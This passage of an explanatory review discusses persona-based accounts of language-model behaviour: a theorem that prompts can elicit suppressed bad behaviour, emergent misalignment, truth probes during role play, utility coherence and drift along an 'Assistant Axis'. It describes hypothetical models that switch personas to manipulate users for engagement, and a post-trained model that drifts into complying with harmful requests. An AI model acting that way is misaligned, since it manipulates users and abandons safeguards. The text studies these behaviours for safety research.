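Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, formalised a similar argument as a theorem. They score every sentence on some kind of behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the model's distribution of text, before any prompt, as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α.

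The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the bad component has some weight (α > 0). Second, it stays bad in every context, with an average score that never rises above some negative number γ. Third, the two components stay distinguishable. Each further sentence written by the bad component must, on average, be more probable under that component than under the good one, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities must average more than a fixed amount β.

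If all three hold, some prompt can bring the whole model's average score down to γ, or as close to it as anyone likes. The length needed grows with log(1/α)/β, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9/β sentences to the required prompt. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it can't protect the model against every hostile prompt.

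The theorem depends on assumptions that are hard to check in a real model. Any model's output can be written as two components, but the theorem also assumes that one of them stays bad and distinguishable in every context, which is a substantial claim. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract such components, so they fine-tuned separate models to behave badly and used those as stand-ins. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 then drifted towards the bad behaviour roughly as the theorem predicts. This shows that the mathematics can describe the drift of a real model, but not that the model contains a component like the stand-ins.

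Wolf and colleagues also found that a hostile user has to supply more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because when the Assistant refuses a request, the refusal becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the good component. However, their estimate of β was about five times higher for the post-trained model than for the base model. They conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and so quicker to bring back.

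The theorem gives only limited support to the argument about causes. It puts everything bad into a single component, which would include both the provocateur and the rogue AI, so its mathematics is the same whether there are two such personas or one. It gives a reason to expect that an undesired behaviour will persist in some form, which is compatible with a single cause that the developer has weakened but not eliminated. The theorem also guarantees only that prompts eliciting the behaviour exist, and does not establish how often an ordinary user would write one.

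### When no persona is at fault

In the worked example, some persona was to blame for each harmful output. *The persona selection model* describes a case in which no persona is to blame. A network has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who lies. Or it might simulate Alice for most questions and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. In that case, the product would mislead its users without either persona lying, because Bob really doesn't know what happened and Alice is never asked.

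In this second case, every character answers honestly, so the fault is entirely in p(z|c) and not in any p(y|z,c). A developer who examined the two characters for dishonesty would find none. Deleting Bob might not help, because the network could switch to another character who knows nothing of 2024. The developer could better diagnose the problem by asking for a single answer about both the Olympics and an event of 2023. A lying Alice would normally still know about the 2023 event, but Bob would not.

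Marks and colleagues call this the router view, because post-training has given the network a mechanism for choosing between personas. In a more worrying version they describe, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch personas until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal. They expect such a mechanism to be simple compared with the personas, and its aim to be predictable from the training. The router view therefore counts against blaming the personas, but it also supplies a single cause, since one switching rule could cause misleading or manipulative replies from many personas, and changing that rule would fix them all.

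The router view lies between two more extreme views. One is the operating-system view, in which the network simulates the characters and has no goals of its own. In a strict version of this view, a post-trained network is still purely a predictor, but it now predicts a different kind of Assistant. A looser version includes small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content regardless of which character would have produced it. The argument about many personas fits the operating-system view best, because all goals in that view belong to the characters.

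On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. If that were true, premise 2 would be false. Outputs that seemed to come from a provocateur and a rogue AI could come from the same hidden agent, and correcting the Assistant would change only the character it plays.

Marks and colleagues give some evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view. Outside the usual chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that identify a user's message, the model continued it with formatting data from a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in such a file. If the network had strong goals of its own, one might expect signs of them here, though a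 sufficiently cautious agent could hide them. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence so far settles which picture is right.

They also consider that a network that predicts stories may predict one in which a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt, which requires neither a bad persona nor a switching rule. The Assistant has no plan to misbehave at the start of the story, and its later misconduct follows from the plot. Examining the Assistant's character early in the conversation would then give no warning.

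### Whether the mixture is a real mechanism

The formula does not prove premise 1, because it can describe any model. Wolf and colleagues point out that any distribution of text can be written as a sum of components, for example by grouping the training text by source. The number of components is then partly up to whoever writes the sum. In the worked example, someone could merge the provocateur and the rogue AI into one villain persona with a weight of 0.10 and a harmful rate of 0.5 in both contexts. The overall rates would still be 5 per cent each, but deleting the villain would now reduce both to zero. The harmful rates alone therefore can't show whether there are two causes or one.

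The mixture is a real mechanism only if something inside the network corresponds to each persona's weight, and changing it changes the output as the formula predicts. Andreas's toy network comes close, since setting its internal state changed which type of author it imitated. Bigelow and colleagues found something similar in a much larger model, where steering worked as if it had changed the model's starting odds. They usually found this effect in only one or a few layers.

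But their equation treats the probability of a persona's typical answer as the probability of the persona itself. It therefore cannot separate selection (the model has given more weight to a psychopath) from realisation (its Assistant has become more willing to agree with psychopathic statements). A developer would need that distinction to decide whether to repair the Assistant or make it more likely to appear.

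Xie and colleagues found another gap between the formula and real networks. In their experiments, larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well. Their theory describes an ideal predictor, so it can't explain this difference. The mixture may describe what a good predictor would do but leave out details of the network that affect its failures.

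For post-trained models, the literal reading also requires fine-tuning to change only the persona weights. Marks and colleagues judge this view "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would get a harmless dice problem; if tails, a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations of the message, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

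Marks and colleagues offer one explanation called persona leakage, in which post-training has made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes, including other characters' lines. If so, p(y|z,c) changes along with p(z|c), and the personas are less separate than the worked example assumes. Suppose training the Assistant also lowered the provocateur's and the rogue AI's harmful rates from 0.5 to 0.1. The rate of harmful output in both contexts would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent even if no persona's weight had changed. A single change in training could then correct more undesired outputs than the argument about many personas suggests, and a single mistake in training could likewise do harm through all the personas.

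## Whether beliefs belong to the persona or to the network

The second premise of the argument about many personas was that beliefs belong to the personas and not to the network. If that were strictly true, then while a chatbot wrote as Charles Darwin, nothing in the network would mark Victorian errors as errors. One such error was the belief that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Researchers can now roughly test this premise by comparing what a model writes in character with its internal activity and with how it responds when someone questions the claim.

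### Asserting, representing and relying

A model can assert a claim, represent it internally as true, or rely on it in later reasoning, and it may do any of these without the others.

People who assert something vouch for it, so "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Someone who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet doesn't vouch for it, and can sensibly add "but I don't believe that." Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 language models sentences of this kind. The models accepted the sentence 40 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading aloud than when she was asserting it. The gap was 53 points when the models reasoned before answering. Their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about the paradox, so this is weak evidence that they understand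 belief. The distinction is still useful here, because a chatbot speaking as Darwin may be closer to reading aloud than to asserting.

A network also has to represent beliefs that it does not treat as facts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces how a model follows a story in which a character is wrong about the state of an object. The model links each character, object and state by the order in which they appeared, and looks up the link when asked what the character thinks. If the model is told that one character can see another, it updates its representation of the observer's beliefs. So finding the aether in a network's activity does not show that the network treats it as real, because the network may represent it only as something Darwin believed in.

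A model's reliance on a claim is easier to observe from outside. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, counts a model as having a belief only when its answers to several related questions agree. Larger models pass this check more often. A stricter test is to dispute the claim, or to ask a question whose answer depends on it.

### How a truth probe works

As a network reads a statement, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes this list as its input. Researchers run the network on many statements that they know to be true or false, then choose a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

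s = w · h + b

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights pick out a direction in the network's activity. If the score also separates statements that the researchers held back, the network represents something along that direction that goes with truth.

Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so researchers can rescale them:

z = (s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F)

Here s_F is the average score of false statements and s_T the average score of true ones. On the resulting scale, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If training raises a false claim's score by 0.1, the claim has moved towards the true statements by a tenth of the gap between the two averages.

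### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model from Meta. They chose ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each of these 15 characters, they had another model write 120 false statements that the character would have believed, and 120 on related topics that the character would have known to be false. All the statements are false today, so if a persona affects the two sets differently, truth alone can't explain the difference.

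They produced the characters in several ways. For some versions, they gave the model only a prompt describing the character, or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 replies written in character. In character training, they started from a short document describing the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that fit the document over its own ordinary replies, and then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they tested emergently misaligned models, which they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

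The model played the character convincingly, answering questions about its identity in character every time with a prompt alone and 98.4 per cent of the time after persona fine-tuning.

The researchers then ran two tests of how deep the beliefs went, adapted from *Believe It or Not* (2025). In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the first stood by the claim. In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For the aether, such a question might be whether light could cross completely empty space.

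| Llama 3.3 70B after | Shift of false claims on the probe | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but showed little commitment to his errors. Under pressure, it often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character. On the rescaled probe, errors the characters would have believed scored 0.43, while truths they would have accepted scored 0.86.

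Both the truth of a claim and the character's beliefs seem to affect whether the persona fine-tuned models defend it. Of the claims that the character (Darwin, for example) would have accepted, the models defended 64.9 per cent of the true ones and 14.2 per cent of the false ones. They defended only 0.5 per cent of the false claims that the character would have rejected. However, the characters may also have been surer of the true claims, which would exaggerate the effect of truth.

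The two influences also look separate inside the model. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would endorse from those the character would reject, and it was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The network therefore seems to represent what Darwin would say separately from what is true.

A prompt describing the character lowered the truth probe's raw scores for every kind of statement. Scores for the character's own errors fell less than scores for the matched falsehoods (at one layer, by 0.91 compared with 1.88), but the errors still did not score among the truths.

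### How much the probe results support

The three probe shifts in the table are slightly different measurements. The +0.05 is the direct shift for errors that the characters would have believed. The +0.124 is the shift for those errors minus the shift for the matched falsehoods, and this difference was +0.201 at a later layer. The +0.28 is an average over denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. Other charged topics moved by between 0.03 and 0.16, and plain facts by only +0.01. So emergent misalignment changed the model's representation of facts mainly on historical atrocities, with smaller changes on other topics.

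The 56 per cent figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because it covers all 13 kinds of statement, including plain facts. The misaligned model defended ordinary factual errors at high rates too, although the probe showed almost no change in them. Some of its commitment must therefore be a general tendency not to back down. This tendency can't explain all of it, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that the same model defended true statements only 35 per cent of the time.

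The amount of training does not explain why emergently misaligned models defend their false claims more often than persona models do. The researchers trained a version of Llama on 7,049 replies in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number of examples as the misaligned model had received. It defended its false claims 3.3 per cent of the time, against 45.8 per cent for the misaligned model in that comparison.

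Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the combined results of their probes and the two behavioural tests. They acknowledge that the probes may track something else, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. This caveat matters most for emergent misalignment, because training on harmful text could make the model treat Holocaust denial as more likely to appear in text without treating it as true. The persona fine-tuned models were more likely to defend individual claims that scored higher on the probe. They defended about 7 per cent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those that scored one above. The same check found no relationship for the misaligned model, so the probe evidence has less independent support in the case where the shift was largest.

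The result for character training depends partly on the choice of probe. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model. With the original probe, the shift at the later layer was only +0.04 instead of +0.201. They attribute the difference to the probe's scale rather than its direction, because the original direction gave +0.39 when they reset the points for zero and one on its scale. The size of the shift is therefore uncertain, but behaviour clearly changed, as the models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after character training than the original model did.

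### When a conversation changes the reading

Role play can sometimes move a truth probe much further. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model from Google. Their training examples included conversations in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, to keep the probes from just detecting which answer the model was about to give.

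They then replayed existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, an AI came to claim it was conscious. In another, an AI explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The readings for general science stayed roughly the same, but those for the subject of the conversation reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

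In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma switched between the two sides. Stories clearly presented as fiction affected the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role play rather than a change in what the model knows. That fits the debate well, since a change in knowledge should not reverse each time the speaker changes.

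These results are the best support here for the premise that the network holds no fixed beliefs, because the character the model played affected even the internal reading that seems to represent truth. But the effect was limited to the topic of the conversation. Darwin's prompt may have changed the readings less because it didn't argue for any of his errors, whereas the chakra conversation focused on the claims that the researchers tested.

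The probe's reading could also reflect the model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in dialogues with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer that the model kept. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings as the model processed its own "yes" or "no", where such an effect would be likely. Their opposite-day examples guard against the effect of an instruction to answer wrongly, but they don't cover the case of a model that has argued for chakras over several turns. Sturgeon and colleagues partly avoided the problem by placing each statement in the user's turn, and they got similar results when they moved it to the model's turn.

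### Beliefs that carry over between roles

Training can have effects well beyond its subject in cases other than emergent misalignment. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or worthless. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, each written as if by someone who held one such belief. The reactions hardly ever named the belief. During training, a prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

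The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six replies to each item, one for each belief studied. On kinds of question the training had not covered, such as how a person copes or explains what happened, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. When the researchers removed the counselling prompt or replaced it with an ordinary assistant prompt, 44 to 88 per cent of the shift remained.

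The belief also affected how often the models used their knowledge. Models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to believe they were capable, on factual questions that both could answer. Without that option, the two did about equally well. A developer who saw only the "I don't know" answers might wrongly conclude that the model had lost knowledge.

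A belief that survives a change of role can't belong only to the character it came with. The models' judgements of other people also moved by similar amounts, including judgements of someone who never appeared in the training, so the belief was not limited to the self. But when Wu and colleagues stated the belief in the prompt without any training, 14 of 16 behavioural effects reappeared, so it is risky to assume that prompts always have superficial effects and training always has deep ones. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses and did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, so their results can't be compared directly with the challenge test.

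### Two kinds of repair

In ordinary role play, then, a model's factual beliefs stay mostly the same across personas, but some training changes the beliefs themselves. A developer needs to know whether role play or changed beliefs produced an undesired output, because the two need different fixes.

Suppose a chatbot tells users that the aether exists. If it is playing a Victorian character while the network still represents modern physics correctly, teaching it physics would add little. The developer should instead change the prompt or make the character less likely to appear. If training has changed what the network represents as true, the claim may persist without the character, and the developer has to retrain the model or undo the training that caused the change. Removing the character, disputing the claim and asking about its consequences would help to distinguish the two cases. No single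 test is enough, since a persona may be stubborn and a probe may respond to something other than truth.

*Believe It or Not* fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treated a false fact as true. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the implanted facts behaved much like real knowledge, except that those contradicting basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. It mattered most that the documents stated the fact directly and agreed with one another, and much less that they looked realistic or came from credible sources. This suggests that a developer tracing a deep-seated error should look for many texts that repeat it consistently, even if each looks unconvincing.

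Models believe a false fact less firmly when it comes from a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes trying to strengthen such beliefs by training a model on documents that matched whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model yielded to repeated push-back more than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact did.

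### Who the believer is

Philosophers disagree about which entity, if any, holds a belief that a chatbot expresses. The answer affects where a faulty belief is located and how broadly a fix should apply.

The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman are interpretationists. On this view, as *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains it, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Lederman think the model as a whole behaves too differently from one conversation to the next to meet this condition. They instead attribute beliefs to instances, where an instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation. A faulty belief is then a pattern in what one instance says and does, and no particular internal representation has to match it. On this account, a simulated Darwin who gives up the aether when questioned and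 reasons without it hardly believes in it. If the same false belief appears in two conversations, two separate instances hold it, but both may do so because of the same weights.

David Chalmers distinguishes a model that pretends to be a character from one that has realised the character, meaning that the character's beliefs and desires have become the system's own. Sturgeon and colleagues designed their two sets of falsehoods partly to make this distinction measurable. If the model is only pretending to be Darwin, nothing in the system believes in the aether, and the fault is that it played Darwin when the user wanted physics. If the model has realised Darwin, something in the system does hold the belief, and correcting the belief means changing whatever holds it. By this standard, persona fine-tuning looks like pretence, emergent misalignment looks more like realisation, and character training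 falls somewhere between them.

Chalmers holds that users talk to a thread, the sequence of model instances that handle a conversation in turn. The thread continues even when the company switches models partway through. A faulty belief would then belong to the conversation and might outlast the model that first expressed it, because the next model reads the same transcript. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model builds its own internal states from that transcript, so they would say that a new mind begins at the switch.

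They also propose two views in which personas matter more. They use "persona" only for stable profiles that a model returns to, such as the Assistant or the malicious character that emergent misalignment produces. On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. If the Assistant gradually gives way to a character who claims to be conscious, one mind has replaced another. The second mind's false beliefs exist only in that part of the conversation, and a developer could end them by bringing the Assistant back.

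Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the AI had come to speak as a conscious being, then altered the internal activity the model had stored for its own side of the conversation while leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the altered version called itself a language model every time. The model's account of itself therefore depended on stored activity as well as on the text, though this was a preliminary test with one model and one conversation.

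On Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that shapes behaviour when a given persona is active. The same mind appears in every conversation that activates the persona. A faulty belief belongs to those shared mechanisms, so one repair could correct it in thousands of conversations and might leave other personas unchanged. Of these positions, this one gives the clearest meaning to finding and removing a root cause. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose among their two views and the simpler view that each instance is one mind.

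In their terms, Darwin is a shallow role on top of a persona, usually the Assistant, rather than a persona himself. Sturgeon and colleagues' results could then mean that the factual beliefs beneath the Darwin role belong to the Assistant and not to the network, in which case premise 2 could still be true. All the models they tested had been through post-training, so their results can't rule this out. Repeating the tests on a base model, which has no default persona, would help. If the tests still registered the aether as false while a base model wrote as Darwin, the beliefs would more plausibly belong to the network. Either way, many roles draw on the same beliefs, so an error in those beliefs could appear in the output of all of them.

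## Stable dispositions after post-training

Shared beliefs could be a common cause of the outputs of many roles, and so could a stable tendency in how a model behaves. Philosophers call a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions a disposition, and their usual example is fragility. A fragile glass can stand on a shelf for years and break only when something strikes it, so the years it stayed intact are not evidence that it was sturdy.

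Psychologists faced a similar puzzle about people, whose behaviour varies so much between situations that some doubted whether personality traits exist. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that the variation can itself be stable. One child may regularly become aggressive when an adult warns him but not when other children tease him, while another child does the reverse. The two may be equally aggressive on average, but each has a lasting "if this happens, he does that" pattern.

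A chatbot that threatens users only in long, emotional conversations may likewise have a stable disposition to do so, even if it behaves well elsewhere. But this definition can be too broad. A network's weights stay the same between conversations, so the same context always gives the same probabilities. In that sense, everything a model does is a stable if-then pattern, even if the model is a pure simulator. A disposition helps explain outputs only if its condition is short enough to state, it persists through changes that shouldn't matter, and it predicts behaviour in untried contexts. A list of ten thousand prompts with their replies doesn't meet these conditions, unlike "it breaks when struck".

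### Preferences in the user's half of the conversation

One of the more surprising signs of such a disposition is the coin-flip test from *The persona selection model*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 overwhelmingly favoured the result that led to the harmless task. That result came from a single message. For a wider test, the researchers paired each of five tasks that the model had tended to choose in earlier tests with each of five that it had tended to avoid. They ran every pair twice, with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 messages. The swap matters because a model might simply write "heads" more often than "tails".

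Across these messages, the post-trained model assigned a substantially higher probability to the result the Assistant would prefer than its base model did. Post-training mostly concerns the Assistant's replies, but here the model was writing the user's words, and the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a user's coin lands.

A second test also used text outside the Assistant's replies. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that claimed to explain how to make anthrax, with no chat formatting. A pure predictor should continue the list of steps, but the model always changed the subject and never added a step. The researchers say that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain extremely harmful material, even outside the Assistant's turns, though they give no counts.

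Both tests come from Anthropic and concern its own models. Anthropic also describes exceptions. Post-trained models mostly continue unformatted text much as base models do, and the Assistant's habits can fail even inside a chat. If a user asks for the same word over and over, the output can eventually turn into something like raw pretraining text, which no helpful character would write. The disposition is therefore real, but it depends on conditions that nobody has yet identified well.

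### Coherent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim of stability in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one state over the other.

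To test whether the choices fitted together, they gave every outcome x a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Equal averages give 50 per cent. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A single set of utilities can fit the data only if the choices are mostly consistent with one ranking.

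The fit improved steadily with model size. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of triples would form a cycle. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. These models also picked their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when they answered freely on questions such as which painting to save from a fire.

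Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues estimated this by fitting a curve for how utility grows with the number of lives saved in each country, then finding which numbers had equal utility. If such a ranking were a stable disposition, it could be a single cause of many biased outputs that look unrelated.

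Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the coherence in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Their fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. This is strong evidence that these models make orderly choices between two options, but it does not establish that the same ranking affects what they do at other times.

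### What happens when the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that GPT-4o valued some lives above others at all. They repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales. The four-point scale forced a preference, and the model again favoured some countries. The five-point scale added "no preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

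The forced choices still weren't random, since they produced a ranking. But the ranking may reflect a stable habit for breaking ties rather than how GPT-4o values lives. Someone who thinks two job candidates are equally good but has to name one may always name the one who comes first in the alphabet. Post-training could also have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal whenever it can, with some bias remaining underneath. Either way, the description of the disposition should include "when forced to choose".

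Khan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in ordinary surveys. They asked five leading models 180 questions from international opinion polls, varying only whether the answer options ran from high to low or low to high and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another task, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted one cultural preference by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

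These results make it harder to interpret *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which compares 106 models with human survey data and claims that advanced models have a "crystallized value core". The paper defines a model's values as a latent, stable preference structure, but critics of survey methods dispute whether such a structure exists.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task rather than the answer scale. They asked five models to make pairwise choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. None of these tasks included an instruction to play someone else. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini had found such comparisons 97 per cent consistent when the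 order of the options changed.

The choice of task mattered much more. Of 300 comparisons between two tasks, 37 per cent showed a statistically significant change, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, so more capable models were not more stable here. In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, the broad order of the categories stayed the same between tasks, but the exchange rate, meaning the number of lives in one region that equalled one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

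The changes were also orderly. The gap between richer and poorer countries in the rankings moved by an average of 1.9 places on questions of taste, but by only 0.4 on factual questions. All five models moved towards Global South countries when writing a video script and towards Global North countries when they had no task. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances that depend on context, rather than a single fixed system of preferences. This resembles the pattern Mischel and Shoda described. It counts against one exchange rate for all contexts but not against dispositions, provided that the stances recur on new questions within each task.

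### Choosing and trying

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes also work as incentives. They gave the same seven models four writing tasks, including essays and translations, and presented each task as a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other models then judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

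Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt described the competition as important and instructed the models to perform well. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without pursuing the preferred ones in its other work, so a bias in forced choices can't by itself explain a bad essay or a faulty translation.

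Two other results from the same experiment fit the idea of a default character better. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" essayist or translator, instead of a "skilled" one, raised its win rate to 61.2 per cent, as expected if the description of the speaker affects how well the speaker writes. When success would fund something plainly harmful, entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed open refusals. The model's reluctance to help with harm seems to affect how well it does the work, as well as whether it does it.

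### Finding the Assistant inside the network

Behavioural tests like these can't show whether the default character has a stable internal counterpart. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They used a separate model to discard answers that didn't express the role. For each remaining role, they averaged the model's internal activity over all the words of the answers. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself.

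The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activity as the Assistant) − (average activity over all the other roles)

Like the direction that a truth probe uses, v is a direction in the space of the network's activations. A reply whose activations lie far along v resembles the Assistant's, and one whose activations lie far in the opposite direction resembles the ghost's or the leviathan's.

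To check that the direction v was more than a product of their subtraction, the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without treating the Assistant as special. In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters to professional ones and pointed much the same way as v. The Assistant lay almost at the professional end, but nearer the middle of every other direction they examined. The distinction between the Assistant and other characters therefore seems to be the main way these models organise characters.

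Changing the activity along the axis also changed behaviour, so this activity helps cause behaviour as well as reflecting it. Qwen normally identified itself as a language model even when a prompt told it to be a debugger. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

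Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues added the direction to the activity of two base models and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The base models had no Assistant, but they already represented the kinds of helpful people that post-training could build one from. Lu and colleagues took the direction from the post-trained versions, so the result shows that the direction means something similar in a base model, but doesn't show that it is equally important there.

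### Drift

If the axis measures how strongly the Assistant is present, activity along it should change when a conversation goes wrong. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the three open models, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. During coding and writing help, the activity stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, it moved steadily towards the other end of the axis, although nobody was trying to break the model's safeguards. Messages caused the most drift when the user disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

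The latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. The researchers infer that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. Drift may therefore be easier to reverse than the odds argument about accumulating evidence suggests. In one conversation, a prompt had turned Qwen into a broker of inside information, and ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the Assistant. Qwen had complied with every earlier harmful request, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

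Drift away from the Assistant makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't determine them. The researchers asked Qwen and the other models harmful questions while they played various roles, and found a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers. That accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role produces more harmful answers, so a developer who knows only that the Assistant has weakened can't tell what has replaced it.

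### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift directly. At each word, their method measures how far the activity h extends along the axis and raises it to a minimum τ if it falls short:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position on the axis, assuming v has length 1. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the bracket is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing. The researchers call this activation capping, although here it sets a floor. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

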